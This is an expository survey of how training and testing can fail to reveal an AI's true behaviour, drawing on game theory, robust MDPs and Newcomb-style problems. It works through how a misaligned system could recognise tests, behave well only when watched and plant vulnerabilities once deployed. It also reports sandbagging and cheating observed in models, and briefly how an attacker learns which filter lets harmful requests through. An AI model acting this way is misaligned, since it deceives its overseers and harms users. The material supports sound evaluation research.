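Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pieces of code, and the engineer labels all of them correctly. A highly capable agent, whether honest or a simulator, gives 1,000 answers that match the labels, so both earn the same reward. Both agents then review 100 new programs with subtle bugs that the engineer would miss. The honest agent reports 100 faulty programs and the simulator reports none. The training feedback did not distinguish the two agents because they differ only on programs the engineer would have mislabeled.

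The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training data but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof defines one reward for giving the most probable true answer and another for matching the evaluator. Both rewards have the same optimal strategies in training, but different ones where the evaluator is wrong.

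Mistakes during training make the problem worse if the AI can learn to predict them. If the engineer always approves a certain kind of bug, and 20 of the 1,000 programs contain it, the honest agent matches 980 labels while the simulator matches all 1,000. By a second theorem, every optimal agent is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because an agent that cannot predict them may still do best by answering honestly.

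### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem shows that training on feedback about behaviour may fail to produce an honest agent, but not how likely that is. It depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. Real training methods probably favour some solutions over others, even when the reward is equal. Whether they reliably favour honest agents is an empirical question, but if they did, and developers had good evidence of this, the theorem would not apply.

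Developers could also use evidence other than behaviour. An honest agent and a simulator give the same answers in training but may compute them differently. Interpretability research tries to identify what a model represents internally, and feedback based on it could in principle favour one over the other. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work. Such feedback would require a method that can distinguish what an AI believes from what it expects an evaluator to say, and that remains reliable when training rewards the AI for passing the test.

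A third possibility is to improve the evaluator. Better instruments can turn a latent variable into an observed one, as the telescope did for Neptune, whose position astronomers had first inferred from the orbit of Uranus. Each mistake developers eliminate leaves fewer situations in which the two agents would behave differently, though developers will probably never observe everything they want to ask about.

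An overseer who receives the same data as an AI may understand less of it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator receives everything the drone's AI receives but cannot interpret the laser data, so the AI may know much more about the size and distance of nearby objects. A model with an arrow from every sensor to the operator would show no difference between what the operator and the AI observe, and could greatly overstate how well the operator can check the AI's answers.

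## Whether an AI can act differently in tests and in deployment

Developers usually test an AI system before releasing it and treat good behaviour in the tests as evidence that it will behave well afterwards. They often use the results to support a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. In a game tree, this argument depends on whether the test and the real decision lie in the same information set. If they do, the system has to follow the same rule in both, so the test samples the rule it will use in deployment. Otherwise, it can follow a different rule in each.

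Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, recall that Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The same pattern can arise unplanned. In one digital evolution experiment, researchers measured replication in particular episodes to weed out organisms that replicated quickly. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. A strategic model can therefore be useful even for a system that does not reason about tests, if its training favours the behaviour that such reasoning would produce.

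### Invest or steal

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that may be put in charge of a user's money. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation. If it steals there, it never receives the real money and gets 0.

An agent that can recognise the simulation invests there, steals afterwards and gets 3. An agent that cannot recognise it has a single probability p of stealing, which applies on both occasions. It receives the money only if it invests in the simulation, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

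(1 − p) × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3] = 1 + p − 2p².

The slope of this curve is 1 − 4p, so the payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/8. Always investing yields 1 and always stealing yields 0, so a fresh random choice each time does better than either fixed rule, as with the absent-minded driver.

The user loses the money only if the agent invests in the simulation and then steals, which has probability 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%. If the agent can recognise the simulation, the user always loses the money, just as if there were no simulation. Adding a second simulation that the agent could not recognise would remove its incentive to steal, because (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), where p is the probability that the agent steals, is highest at p = 0.

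Replacing the agent with two players, as Gilboa did with the driver, would again add a strategy that the real agent does not have. Even if chance assigns one player to simulation and the other to reality, and neither knows which it is in, one could always invest and the other always steal. They would get 3 half the time, for an average of 3/2. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also require both players to steal with the same probability, which brings the best payoff back to 9/8.

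### A coding assistant with a clean record

Kovařík and colleagues work through a larger example. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. If the assistant never produces insecure code in them, the company uses it 10,000 times. Beforehand, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it prefers to "defect" by planting security vulnerabilities once deployed. An aligned assistant always passes. If a misaligned one passes with probability f, then by Bayes' rule

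P(misaligned, given a pass) = f/(1 + f).

Everything depends on f, which can be almost 0 or exactly 1 depending on what the assistant can recognise:

| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Average vulnerabilities if it is deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a fixed 1% of inputs | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
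| Recognises no tests and chooses its defection rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |

In the first row, f is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is very strong evidence. In the second row, the assistant complies in every test and defects in every real use, so the company learns nothing about its intentions. A pass would still show that the assistant can write secure code, which matters if the company is worried about incompetence. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the assistant might be hiding what it can do.

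For the third row, suppose each real use is worth 1 to the assistant if it defects and u if it complies, and not being deployed is worth 0. It chooses p to maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u].

If u = 0, the best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and plants about ten vulnerabilities if it does.

Running more tests would not catch this assistant more often. With 10,000 tests, it would lower its defection rate to about 1 in 10,000 and still pass 37% of the time, but it would plant only one vulnerability on average. Tests can protect the company by screening out misaligned systems or by disciplining the ones that remain, and here the extra tests only discipline the assistant. *Friend or Foe* (2025) summarises a 2024 result that, with enough tests and an AI that cannot recall them, screening and discipline together give the tester the best possible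 outcome.

The probability of misalignment can be a poor guide to the danger. If a compliant use is worth at least 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as a vulnerability (u ≥ 1/1,001), its best choice is never to defect. It always passes the tests, so the probability that it is misaligned stays at 50%. It also does no harm in deployment, but only as long as it cannot tell that the tests are over.

Tewolde and colleagues' benchmarks for forgetful agents include tests in several settings, such as city and motorway driving for an autonomous car. An agent may behave well in one setting to get the chance to misbehave in another, so good behavior in the first is weak evidence of good behavior in the second.

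### Clues that appear only in deployment

Between these extremes, Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that usually cannot tell whether it is being tested or deployed, but sometimes finds a "smoking gun", something that could appear in only one of the two. The assistant remembers nothing from one input to the next. It should comply if it has proof that it is in a test and defect if it has proof that it is deployed. The difficult case is an input with no proof either way.

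Suppose tests never give themselves away, but a share Q of real uses contains proof of deployment. Let d be the probability that the assistant defects without proof, and keep u = 0. Its average payoff per planned use is

(1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [Q + (1 − Q)d].

At d = 0 the slope is 1 − 1,001Q, so if Q is at least 1/1,001 the assistant should never defect without proof. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. If Q is 1%, it plants 100 vulnerabilities on average, as many as the assistant that defects on a fixed 1% of inputs. A clean record would cut the probability of misalignment to 1 in 23,000 if a misaligned assistant defected at that fixed rate, but here it leaves the probability at 50%.

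A system can use the date as proof that it is no longer being tested. According to Kovařík and colleagues, HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them, because HP had programmed a firmware update to take effect only after several months.

Clues that appear only in tests do less damage. If 900 of the 1,000 tests are unmistakable, the assistant complies in those, but it must still limit how often it defects because it can't recognize the other 100. It defects on about 1% of the inputs without a clue, which means about 100 vulnerabilities instead of ten, and it still has a 63% chance of failing. It should defect on every input without a clue only if at least 99.9% of the tests are unmistakable.

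The evaluator may also be unable to recognise the harm. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, "pretend", which serves the assistant's aims as well as possible without any risk of detection, perhaps by inserting a vulnerability too subtle for the company's reviewers. A misaligned assistant would never choose to comply, since pretending looks the same to the evaluator and is worth more to the assistant. By the earlier calculation, if pretending is worth at least 1/1,001 as much as open defection, the assistant does best by pretending every time, and it is certain to pass. More realistic tests would not help, because the evaluator would still be unable to detect the harm.

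### Noisy cues

Real AI systems rarely have proof of whether they are being tested. They may see details that make a test more or less likely, such as a file name that looks invented or an unusually patient user. The formal model should then include a signal that is correlated with being tested. Each information set contains all the situations that produce the same signal, and may include both tests and real uses.

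Suppose the agent in the invest-or-steal example sees a signal, "looks simulated" or "looks real", that is correct with probability a on each occasion, independently. It should always invest when the situation looks simulated. If it steals with probability y when the situation looks real, it steals in the simulation with probability (1 − a)y and in reality with probability ay. Its expected payoff is

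[1 − (1 − a)y] × (1 + 2ay).

The best y is (3a − 1)/(4a(1 − a)), capped at 1 once a exceeds about 0.64.

| Accuracy of the signal | Steals when it looks real | Fails the simulation | User loses the money | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 19% | 1.13 |
| 60% | 83% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 75% | 100% | 25% | 56% | 1.88 |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 81% | 2.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |

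With even a weak signal, one that is 60% accurate rather than 50%, the simulation catches the agent more often, but the user also loses the money more often. A tester who saw only the increase in failures might conclude that the simulation had become more effective.

In the coding example, the assistant can risk exposure in only about one of every 1,000 tests, so it concentrates its defections on inputs that look real. With u = 0, it plants about 10 × a/(1 − a) vulnerabilities if it is deployed, where a is its accuracy. That is 30 vulnerabilities at 75% accuracy, 90 at 90% and 990 at 99%. It passes testing 37% of the time in each case.

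The ratio a/(1 − a), which compares how often a cue appears in deployment with how often it appears in tests, matters more than average accuracy. A cue that appears in 1% of real uses and never in tests lets the assistant classify only 50.5% of situations correctly, but it makes a clean test record worthless. Evaluators who know about such a cue can add it to their tests. If it appeared in one test in 1,000, an assistant that kept relying on it would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 tests.

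### Measuring how well models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute measured this ability in tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. The test environment imitated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and another language model played the user and made up the tools' output.

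To find out what made a test recognisable, the researchers collected records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran them again in the simulated environment. They also ran sabotage scenarios there, such as asking a model to help reduce self-preservation in its successor. The repeated tasks are the same as the real ones, so comparing the two tests whether the environment looks fake. Comparing the real records with the sabotage scenarios also includes the effect of an unusual task.

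The Claude models then saw two transcripts at a time and had to choose which was more likely to be a test. When the tasks were the same, most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. They were much more accurate on the sabotage scenarios, and often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues note that a task that makes the model suspicious does not invalidate a test if the same task also occurs in deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. Suspicion does matter for dangerous tasks that nobody has yet given these models in deployment.

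The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught, as the assistant with a smoking gun does. An accuracy near 50% on ordinary tasks does not rule this out, because a rare but decisive cue could have little effect on the average.

Other studies have found that models recognize tests better than this. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites earlier work on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, in which the best results among nine leading models were an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so 0.5 is chance. The institute's 62% is a comparable measure. If the ratings for tests and for real transcripts follow bell curves of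 equal width, scores of 0.62, 0.83 and 0.95 correspond to judging single transcripts correctly about 59%, 75% and 88% of the time. In the invest-or-steal example, the user would lose the money 32%, 56% and 77% of the time, respectively.

These measurements cover what models can say when asked, but a model may also carry the information without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model.

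Researchers also count how often models bring up testing unprompted. In the institute's scenarios, Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its reasoning. These rates cannot be used directly in the calculation above because they cover only tests. If a model suspected a test equally often in real use, its suspicion would not help it tell the two apart. The rates also depend on how models word their answers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that comments about testing rose by about 30% over an earlier model, mainly because the newer model refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.

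### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that can recognise tests has more strategies to choose from, but it may still behave the same way in tests and in deployment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". A safety case can rest on evidence that a model cannot recognise tests or on evidence that recognising them does not change its behaviour. The second kind is harder to get because it requires comparing how the model behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

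Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which recognizing a test did change the result. Claude 3.7 was taking a biology test, and its instructions implied that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones, so the answers alone would not have revealed its earlier plan.

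Evidence is mixed on how often AI models act differently in tests and in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than one percentage point, and another in which stating an awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

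The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test, so that the result doesn't depend on how well the model recognises tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports this experiment on a task designed to elicit cheating. Adding a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, so a tester who always included the line would have underestimated cheating without it by a factor of about five. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The 34% is also not a deployment rate, since the model may have assigned some probability to being in a test even without the line.

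The system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring action than a count of remarks about testing does. As cheema reports, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the other results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 had already listed as one limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic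 believed.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra raise the same problem. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may respect limits more, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test, and the score alone is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

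Giving a model tasks that are less obviously tests can help separate the two explanations. On peralice's own set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming benchmark task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws.

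## What a worst-case environment is allowed to know

Even an AI system that behaves the same way in tests and in deployment can fail if the two environments differ. Designers estimate an environment's probabilities from limited data, so they know the real ones only roughly. A robust Markov decision process allows for this by replacing the single transition function of an MDP with a set 𝒫 of transition functions that fit the evidence. The agent looks for the strategy π with the best guaranteed result:

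max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. The agent chooses a strategy, and an adversary, often called "nature", replies with the probabilities that are worst for it.

The adversary is only a device for calculating the worst case, but the modeller still has to decide what its choices can depend on. In the formula, they can depend on the agent's strategy but not on the results of the agent's random draws. This is different from modelling a real environment that predicts the agent. The modeller must also decide whether the adversary can choose probabilities independently in each state, change them over time, or see the agent's action before choosing. Each extra power gives the adversary more strategies, which can lower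 the guarantee but never raise it.

### One coin or two

Suppose an agent passes through two states in turn, and the same coin decides what happens in both. The coin's chance of heads, p, is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent earns 1 for heads in the first state and 1 for tails in the second, so its expected reward is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is.

If the adversary may choose a separate bias for each state, it will choose 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The expected reward is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which no single coin can produce. If the agent could take a guaranteed payment of 0.9 instead of playing, it should refuse the payment if there is one coin and accept it if there are two.

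Rectangularity is the assumption that the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. It is named for the shape of the set of possible choices. If the adversary chooses the biases p₁ and p₂ of two coins separately, the possible pairs (p₁, p₂) fill a square, but if one coin is used in both places, p₁ must equal p₂ and only the square's diagonal is possible.

In real problems, uncertain probabilities are often linked, as in the shared-coin example. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of patients whose chances of moving between health states all depend on common factors, such as genetic background. Statistical estimation can also create links. A joint confidence region limits the combined error in all the estimated probabilities, so a large error in one leaves less room for errors in the others.

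### Four kinds of adversary

| Adversary | What it can choose |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with linked parameters | One complete set of probabilities at the start, such as a single bias for the shared coin |
| s-rectangular | The probabilities in each state, independently of its choices in other states |
| (s, a)-rectangular | The probabilities for each action in each state, independently of all its other choices |
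| History-dependent | New probabilities at every step, based on everything that has happened so far |

These categories overlap. Rectangularity concerns which combinations of probabilities are possible, and dependence on history concerns whether those probabilities can change. For example, an s-rectangular adversary might keep the same probabilities in each state forever or change them on every visit.

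An example from Grand-Clément shows how much these powers matter. It amounts to a repeated choice between two routes, one open and one blocked, where the agent earns 1 each time it picks the open one. Over ten days, the agent can guarantee the following:

| What the adversary can do | Best guaranteed total |
|---|---|
| Choose the open route once, for all ten days | 9.5 |
| Choose the open route again each day, without seeing which one the agent picks | 5 |
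| Choose the result of each route separately | 0 |

Against a fixed adversary, the agent picks a route at random on the first day and is right half the time. Either way, it learns which route is open, so it succeeds on the other nine days. If the open route can change daily, the agent can do no better than choose at random each day. Both adversaries are s-rectangular and must leave one route open. An (s, a)-rectangular adversary can block both routes, which is equivalent to seeing the agent's choice and then blocking that route.

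### When step-by-step calculation works

Dynamic programming solves a decision problem one state at a time. For a robust problem it uses the robust Bellman equation,

u(s) = max over φ of [ min over pₛ in 𝒫ₛ of E(r + γu(s′)) ],

where φ gives the agent's probabilities for its actions in state s, pₛ is the adversary's choice there, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The equation sets up a separate small contest in every state, and the adversary can choose afresh in each. Applied to the shared coin, this method gives 0.8 instead of 1. Applied to the two routes, it gives 5, even if the open route never changes.

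Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the equation gives the right value for rectangular adversaries. They let each side condition on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone. Combining these possibilities with four assumptions about the available choices gives 36 cases, and the equation can fail in five of them:

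| Adversary's choices | Agent's choices | Cases in which the equation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each state and action | Random or deterministic | None |
| Separate for each state, from a convex set | Random | None |
| Separate for each state, from a non-convex set | Random | The adversary is fixed, and the agent uses the time or its memory |
| Separate for each state, from any set | Deterministic only | The same two cases, and a third in which the adversary uses the time but not the history, while the agent uses its memory |

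A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The set in the routes example is initially non-convex, because the adversary can only choose which of the two routes is open. If it can instead fix any probability p that the first route is open on a given day, it will choose p = 1/2. This leaves the agent nothing useful to learn, and the guarantee falls from 9.5 to 5. Grand-Clément shows that with convex s-rectangular sets and a technical condition, there is always an optimal strategy that uses only the current state, though it may have to randomise.

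This result is about the guarantee, and memory can still help when the worst case does not occur. An agent that picks a route at random on the first day and then favours whichever has been open more often also guarantees 5, and it does better than a coin toss for every p other than 1/2.

All five failures occur when the agent can condition on something the adversary cannot. If the adversary can use at least as much information as the agent, the equation is always valid. Wang and colleagues relate the failures to the agent's ability to learn about the worst-case adversary through a sequence of well-chosen actions. The equation cannot represent this learning because it lets the adversary choose again in every state, regardless of what its earlier choices revealed.

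An agent that is not allowed to randomise can also gain by imitating randomness. Against a fixed adversary, always taking the same route guarantees nothing, but alternating between the two routes guarantees 5. If the open route can change with the date, the agent could base its choice on an earlier chance event, such as whether it rained overnight, as long as the adversary cannot take that event into account.

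Without rectangularity, even the best action in a state can depend on where the agent might have started. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the better action in state A is worth 1 − p. In state B, one action is worth 0 and the other 2p − 1. The same unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, applies in both states. An agent certain to start in B should take the 0, since the alternative might be worth −1. But if it is equally likely to start in A or B, it should choose at random in B, for an expected reward of

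1/2 × (1 − p) + 1/2 × 1/2 × (2p − 1) = 1/4,

whatever p is. Always taking the 0 in B would guarantee nothing, because p might be 1. The risky action in B works as a hedge, since it pays well exactly when A pays badly. An analysis that gave each state its own p would miss this.

Linked uncertainty is also hard to compute with. For general sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed strategy is NP-hard. With a rectangular set, standard methods can solve the same task because it is an ordinary MDP with the adversary as the decision maker. Rectangularity is therefore popular partly because it makes problems tractable, whether or not it describes the uncertainty accurately.

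### Learning over a long run

Learning matters most when the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time, because early mistakes then don't affect the average. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) shows that the Bellman equation for this case, if it has a solution, gives the right value when both the agent and the adversary can use the whole history. It can give the wrong value when the agent has memory and the adversary is fixed.

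The 2026 paper by Wang and Si studies the fixed adversary with linked parameters and finds a solution that does not need the equation. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned if it had known the true probabilities. A strategy gives the best possible guarantee if its average regret per step shrinks to zero at a uniform rate across every environment in the set. Ordinary learning algorithms can achieve this under a condition called weak communication, which means roughly that no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from the better parts of the environment. Wang and Si also construct a set of environments without weak communication in which every strategy's regret grows in proportion to time.

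The condition is a serious restriction for safety, because the most worrying mistakes are often irreversible. If taking the blocked route destroyed the agent, it could not use what it learned on the first day. Large early losses can also occur despite a good long-run average. Wang and Si therefore design a strategy that first assumes the worst-case environment, tests that assumption against the data, and starts to learn only if the data do not fit. Its expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below what the guaranteed average would give over the same period.

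### When the agent sees only part of the state

A robust POMDP combines uncertain probabilities with hidden states. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses "stickiness" for whether nature's choices of those probabilities persist. In its example of a delivery drone, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature should choose once. Wind varies, so nature should be able to choose again. In an intermediate case, a city might try out different positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one.

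In a fully observable problem with an (s, a)-rectangular set, the optimal value is the same whether or not nature's choices persist, because the agent doesn't need memory and nature has no reason to vary its choice. Bovy and colleagues show that persistence can affect the optimal value when states are hidden. In their example, the agent receives one of two clues, each with probability 1/2. After the second clue, it is always in a hidden state governed by an unknown probability q. After the first, it has a 10% chance of being in that state and a 90% chance of being in a state governed by a second unknown probability. Both unknown probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

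If nature must choose q once, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ by choosing its actions so that a higher q increases its reward after the first clue by exactly as much as it decreases its reward after the second. If nature can choose q after seeing which clue the agent received, this hedge fails and the guarantee falls to 65½. This happens for the same reason as with the shared coin, even though the set here is (s, a)-rectangular. Rectangularity makes nature's choices in different states independent, but here the agent reaches the same state with two different memories, and only persistence requires nature to use the same q for both.

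The order of moves can matter much more, as it did when the agent had to guess how an opponent had placed a coin. In a second example, one action yields 300 with probability p and the other yields 300 with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent can guarantee an average of 150 if nature chooses p without seeing the action, but only 30 if nature sees the action before choosing p.

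Published methods for robust POMDPs differ on how often nature chooses the model and whether it sees the agent's action first, and papers often leave these assumptions unstated. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier papers. In four, the solution method lets nature choose again at every step, after seeing the agent's action. In the other two, nature chooses once, before the agent acts. One of the four defines its problem with a fixed but unknown model, then solves it with a method that lets the model change.

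### When a too-powerful adversary is a safe assumption

Giving the adversary extra strategies is safe if the aim is to show that a particular strategy performs well enough. If a designer needs an expected reward of at least 0.7 from the shared coin, a calculated worst case of 0.8 shows that the requirement is met, even though the adversary in the calculation is unrealistic. This guarantee holds as long as the set contains the real environment and the reward measures what the designer cares about. But if the designer needs 0.9, a result of 0.8 does not show that the system is unsafe, since the real value is 1 and meets the requirement.

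Comparing the agent's strategies is less reliable, because the environment's surplus strategies may hurt one more than another. The agent that accepts 0.9 instead of playing for 1 loses a little. Wang and colleagues warn that, in practice, an adversary that is too strong can make an agent impractically cautious. It can also make useful safeguards look worthless. If the open route might change every day, remembering past results adds nothing to the guarantee of 5, so an analyst might conclude that keeping records of failures is pointless. But if the route is in fact fixed, those records are worth another 4.5 successes.

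The error runs the other way when the analyst wants the agent in the model to fail. Suppose an attacker sends an AI system one of two kinds of harmful request each day, and a filter blocks one kind. The attacker is the agent, and the filter is its environment. If the filter can change daily, the attacker is guaranteed only five expected successes in ten days. But if it never changes, the attacker learns which kind gets through and can expect at least 9.5. Letting the environment change daily is a cautious assumption when designing a trusted agent, but here it understates the threat by almost half.

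An adversary that is too weak can be worse still. The table shows the guaranteed number of successes in ten days for two strategies in the routes example:

| Strategy | Open route is fixed | Open route can change daily |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from the first day and never reconsider | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin each day | 5 | 5 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that the environment is fixed would choose the first strategy, and an environment that changes after the first day could defeat that strategy every time. A designer can also make this mistake by leaving hidden variables out of the model. Wang and colleagues point out that an environment with variables the agent cannot observe will seem to the agent to depend on the past, and they suggest modeling it with a history-dependent adversary.

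When the source of the uncertainty is unclear, a modeller can calculate the result for both a fixed adversary and a changing one, if both calculations are feasible. For the shared coin, the result is 1 with a fixed adversary and 0.8 with a changing one. If the decision would be the same at either value, the modeller does not need to know which model is right to make it.

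## Environments that predict the agent

Some real environments respond to what the agent is going to do because someone in them has predicted it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

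### What the predictor has access to

The story does not explain how the predictor knows what the agent will do. This hardly matters if the agent always makes the same choice, but it can matter a great deal if the agent tosses a fair coin:

| Predictor | Always one-box | Always two-box | Toss a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the action in advance | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Knows the strategy and guesses at random with the same probabilities | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
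| Knows the strategy and fills the box if one-boxing is at least as likely as two-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,500 |
| Knows the strategy and fills the box only if one-boxing is certain | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

The coin-tosser's average payoff is the same with the first two predictors, but the possible payoffs differ. If the predictor knows the action, the agent always leaves with either $1 million or $1,000. If the predictor knows only the strategy, its guess is independent of the toss, so the agent may also leave with nothing or with $1,001,000.

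Knowing the strategy does not help predict the toss, because the strategy is the same whichever way the coin lands. A predictor would need access to whatever determines the result. If the agent is a program that uses pseudo-random numbers, a predictor with its source code and seed can compute the result, and to that predictor the program is deterministic.

In a problem called Death in Damascus, this extra access changes the average too. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he expects the man to be. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, choosing a city by a fair coin is worth 5 on average when Death knows the strategy but not the toss, but every strategy is worth 0 when Death can also predict the toss.

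A predictor may also rely only on evidence correlated with the agent's strategy, such as a record of its past choices. An agent that has always one-boxed and now switches to two-boxing could then collect $1,001,000. A model in which the prediction depends on the agent's current strategy would instead give a payoff of $1,000.

### Rewards that depend on the strategy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) defines a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transitions T(s, a, π) and rewards R(s, a, s′, π) may depend on the strategy π as well as the state and action. Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose maker tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers do not know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better. But once many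 such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, drivers may cut them off more often. The experiment misses this response to the strategy because it measured only the effect of careful actions.

Some versions of Newcomb's problem do not need the extra input. If the predictor predicts the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the reward depends only on the action, and an ordinary MDP is enough.

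Bell and colleagues mostly assume that small changes in the strategy cause only small changes in transitions and rewards. This holds if the predictor estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling its behaviour, but not if the predictor fills the box exactly when one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. The agent then has no best strategy, because one-boxing with probability 50.1% is better than 51%, and 50.01% is better still, but at exactly 50% the agent loses the million.

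### What a learner can converge to

A value-based learner estimates the average return from each action and gradually concentrates on the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a strategy strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected return, given that the agent follows that strategy:

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max over a′ of q_π(a′ | s).

Here q_π(a | s) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and otherwise following π. They prove that if the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimate, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable strategy.

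In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold 10 and the transparent box holds 5. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor independently fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then yields 10p on average and two-boxing yields 10p + 5:

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Average for the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
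| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, so the learner does it more and more often, and its earnings fall from 10 towards 5. Its estimates are correct at each stage, but they don't account for how a change in p changes the returns from both actions. A learner that assigned values to whole strategies would find that always one-boxing is best.

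The result holds only if the learner keeps trying both actions. A learner that stopped two-boxing early enough could one-box forever, because it would never gather the evidence that two-boxing pays more.

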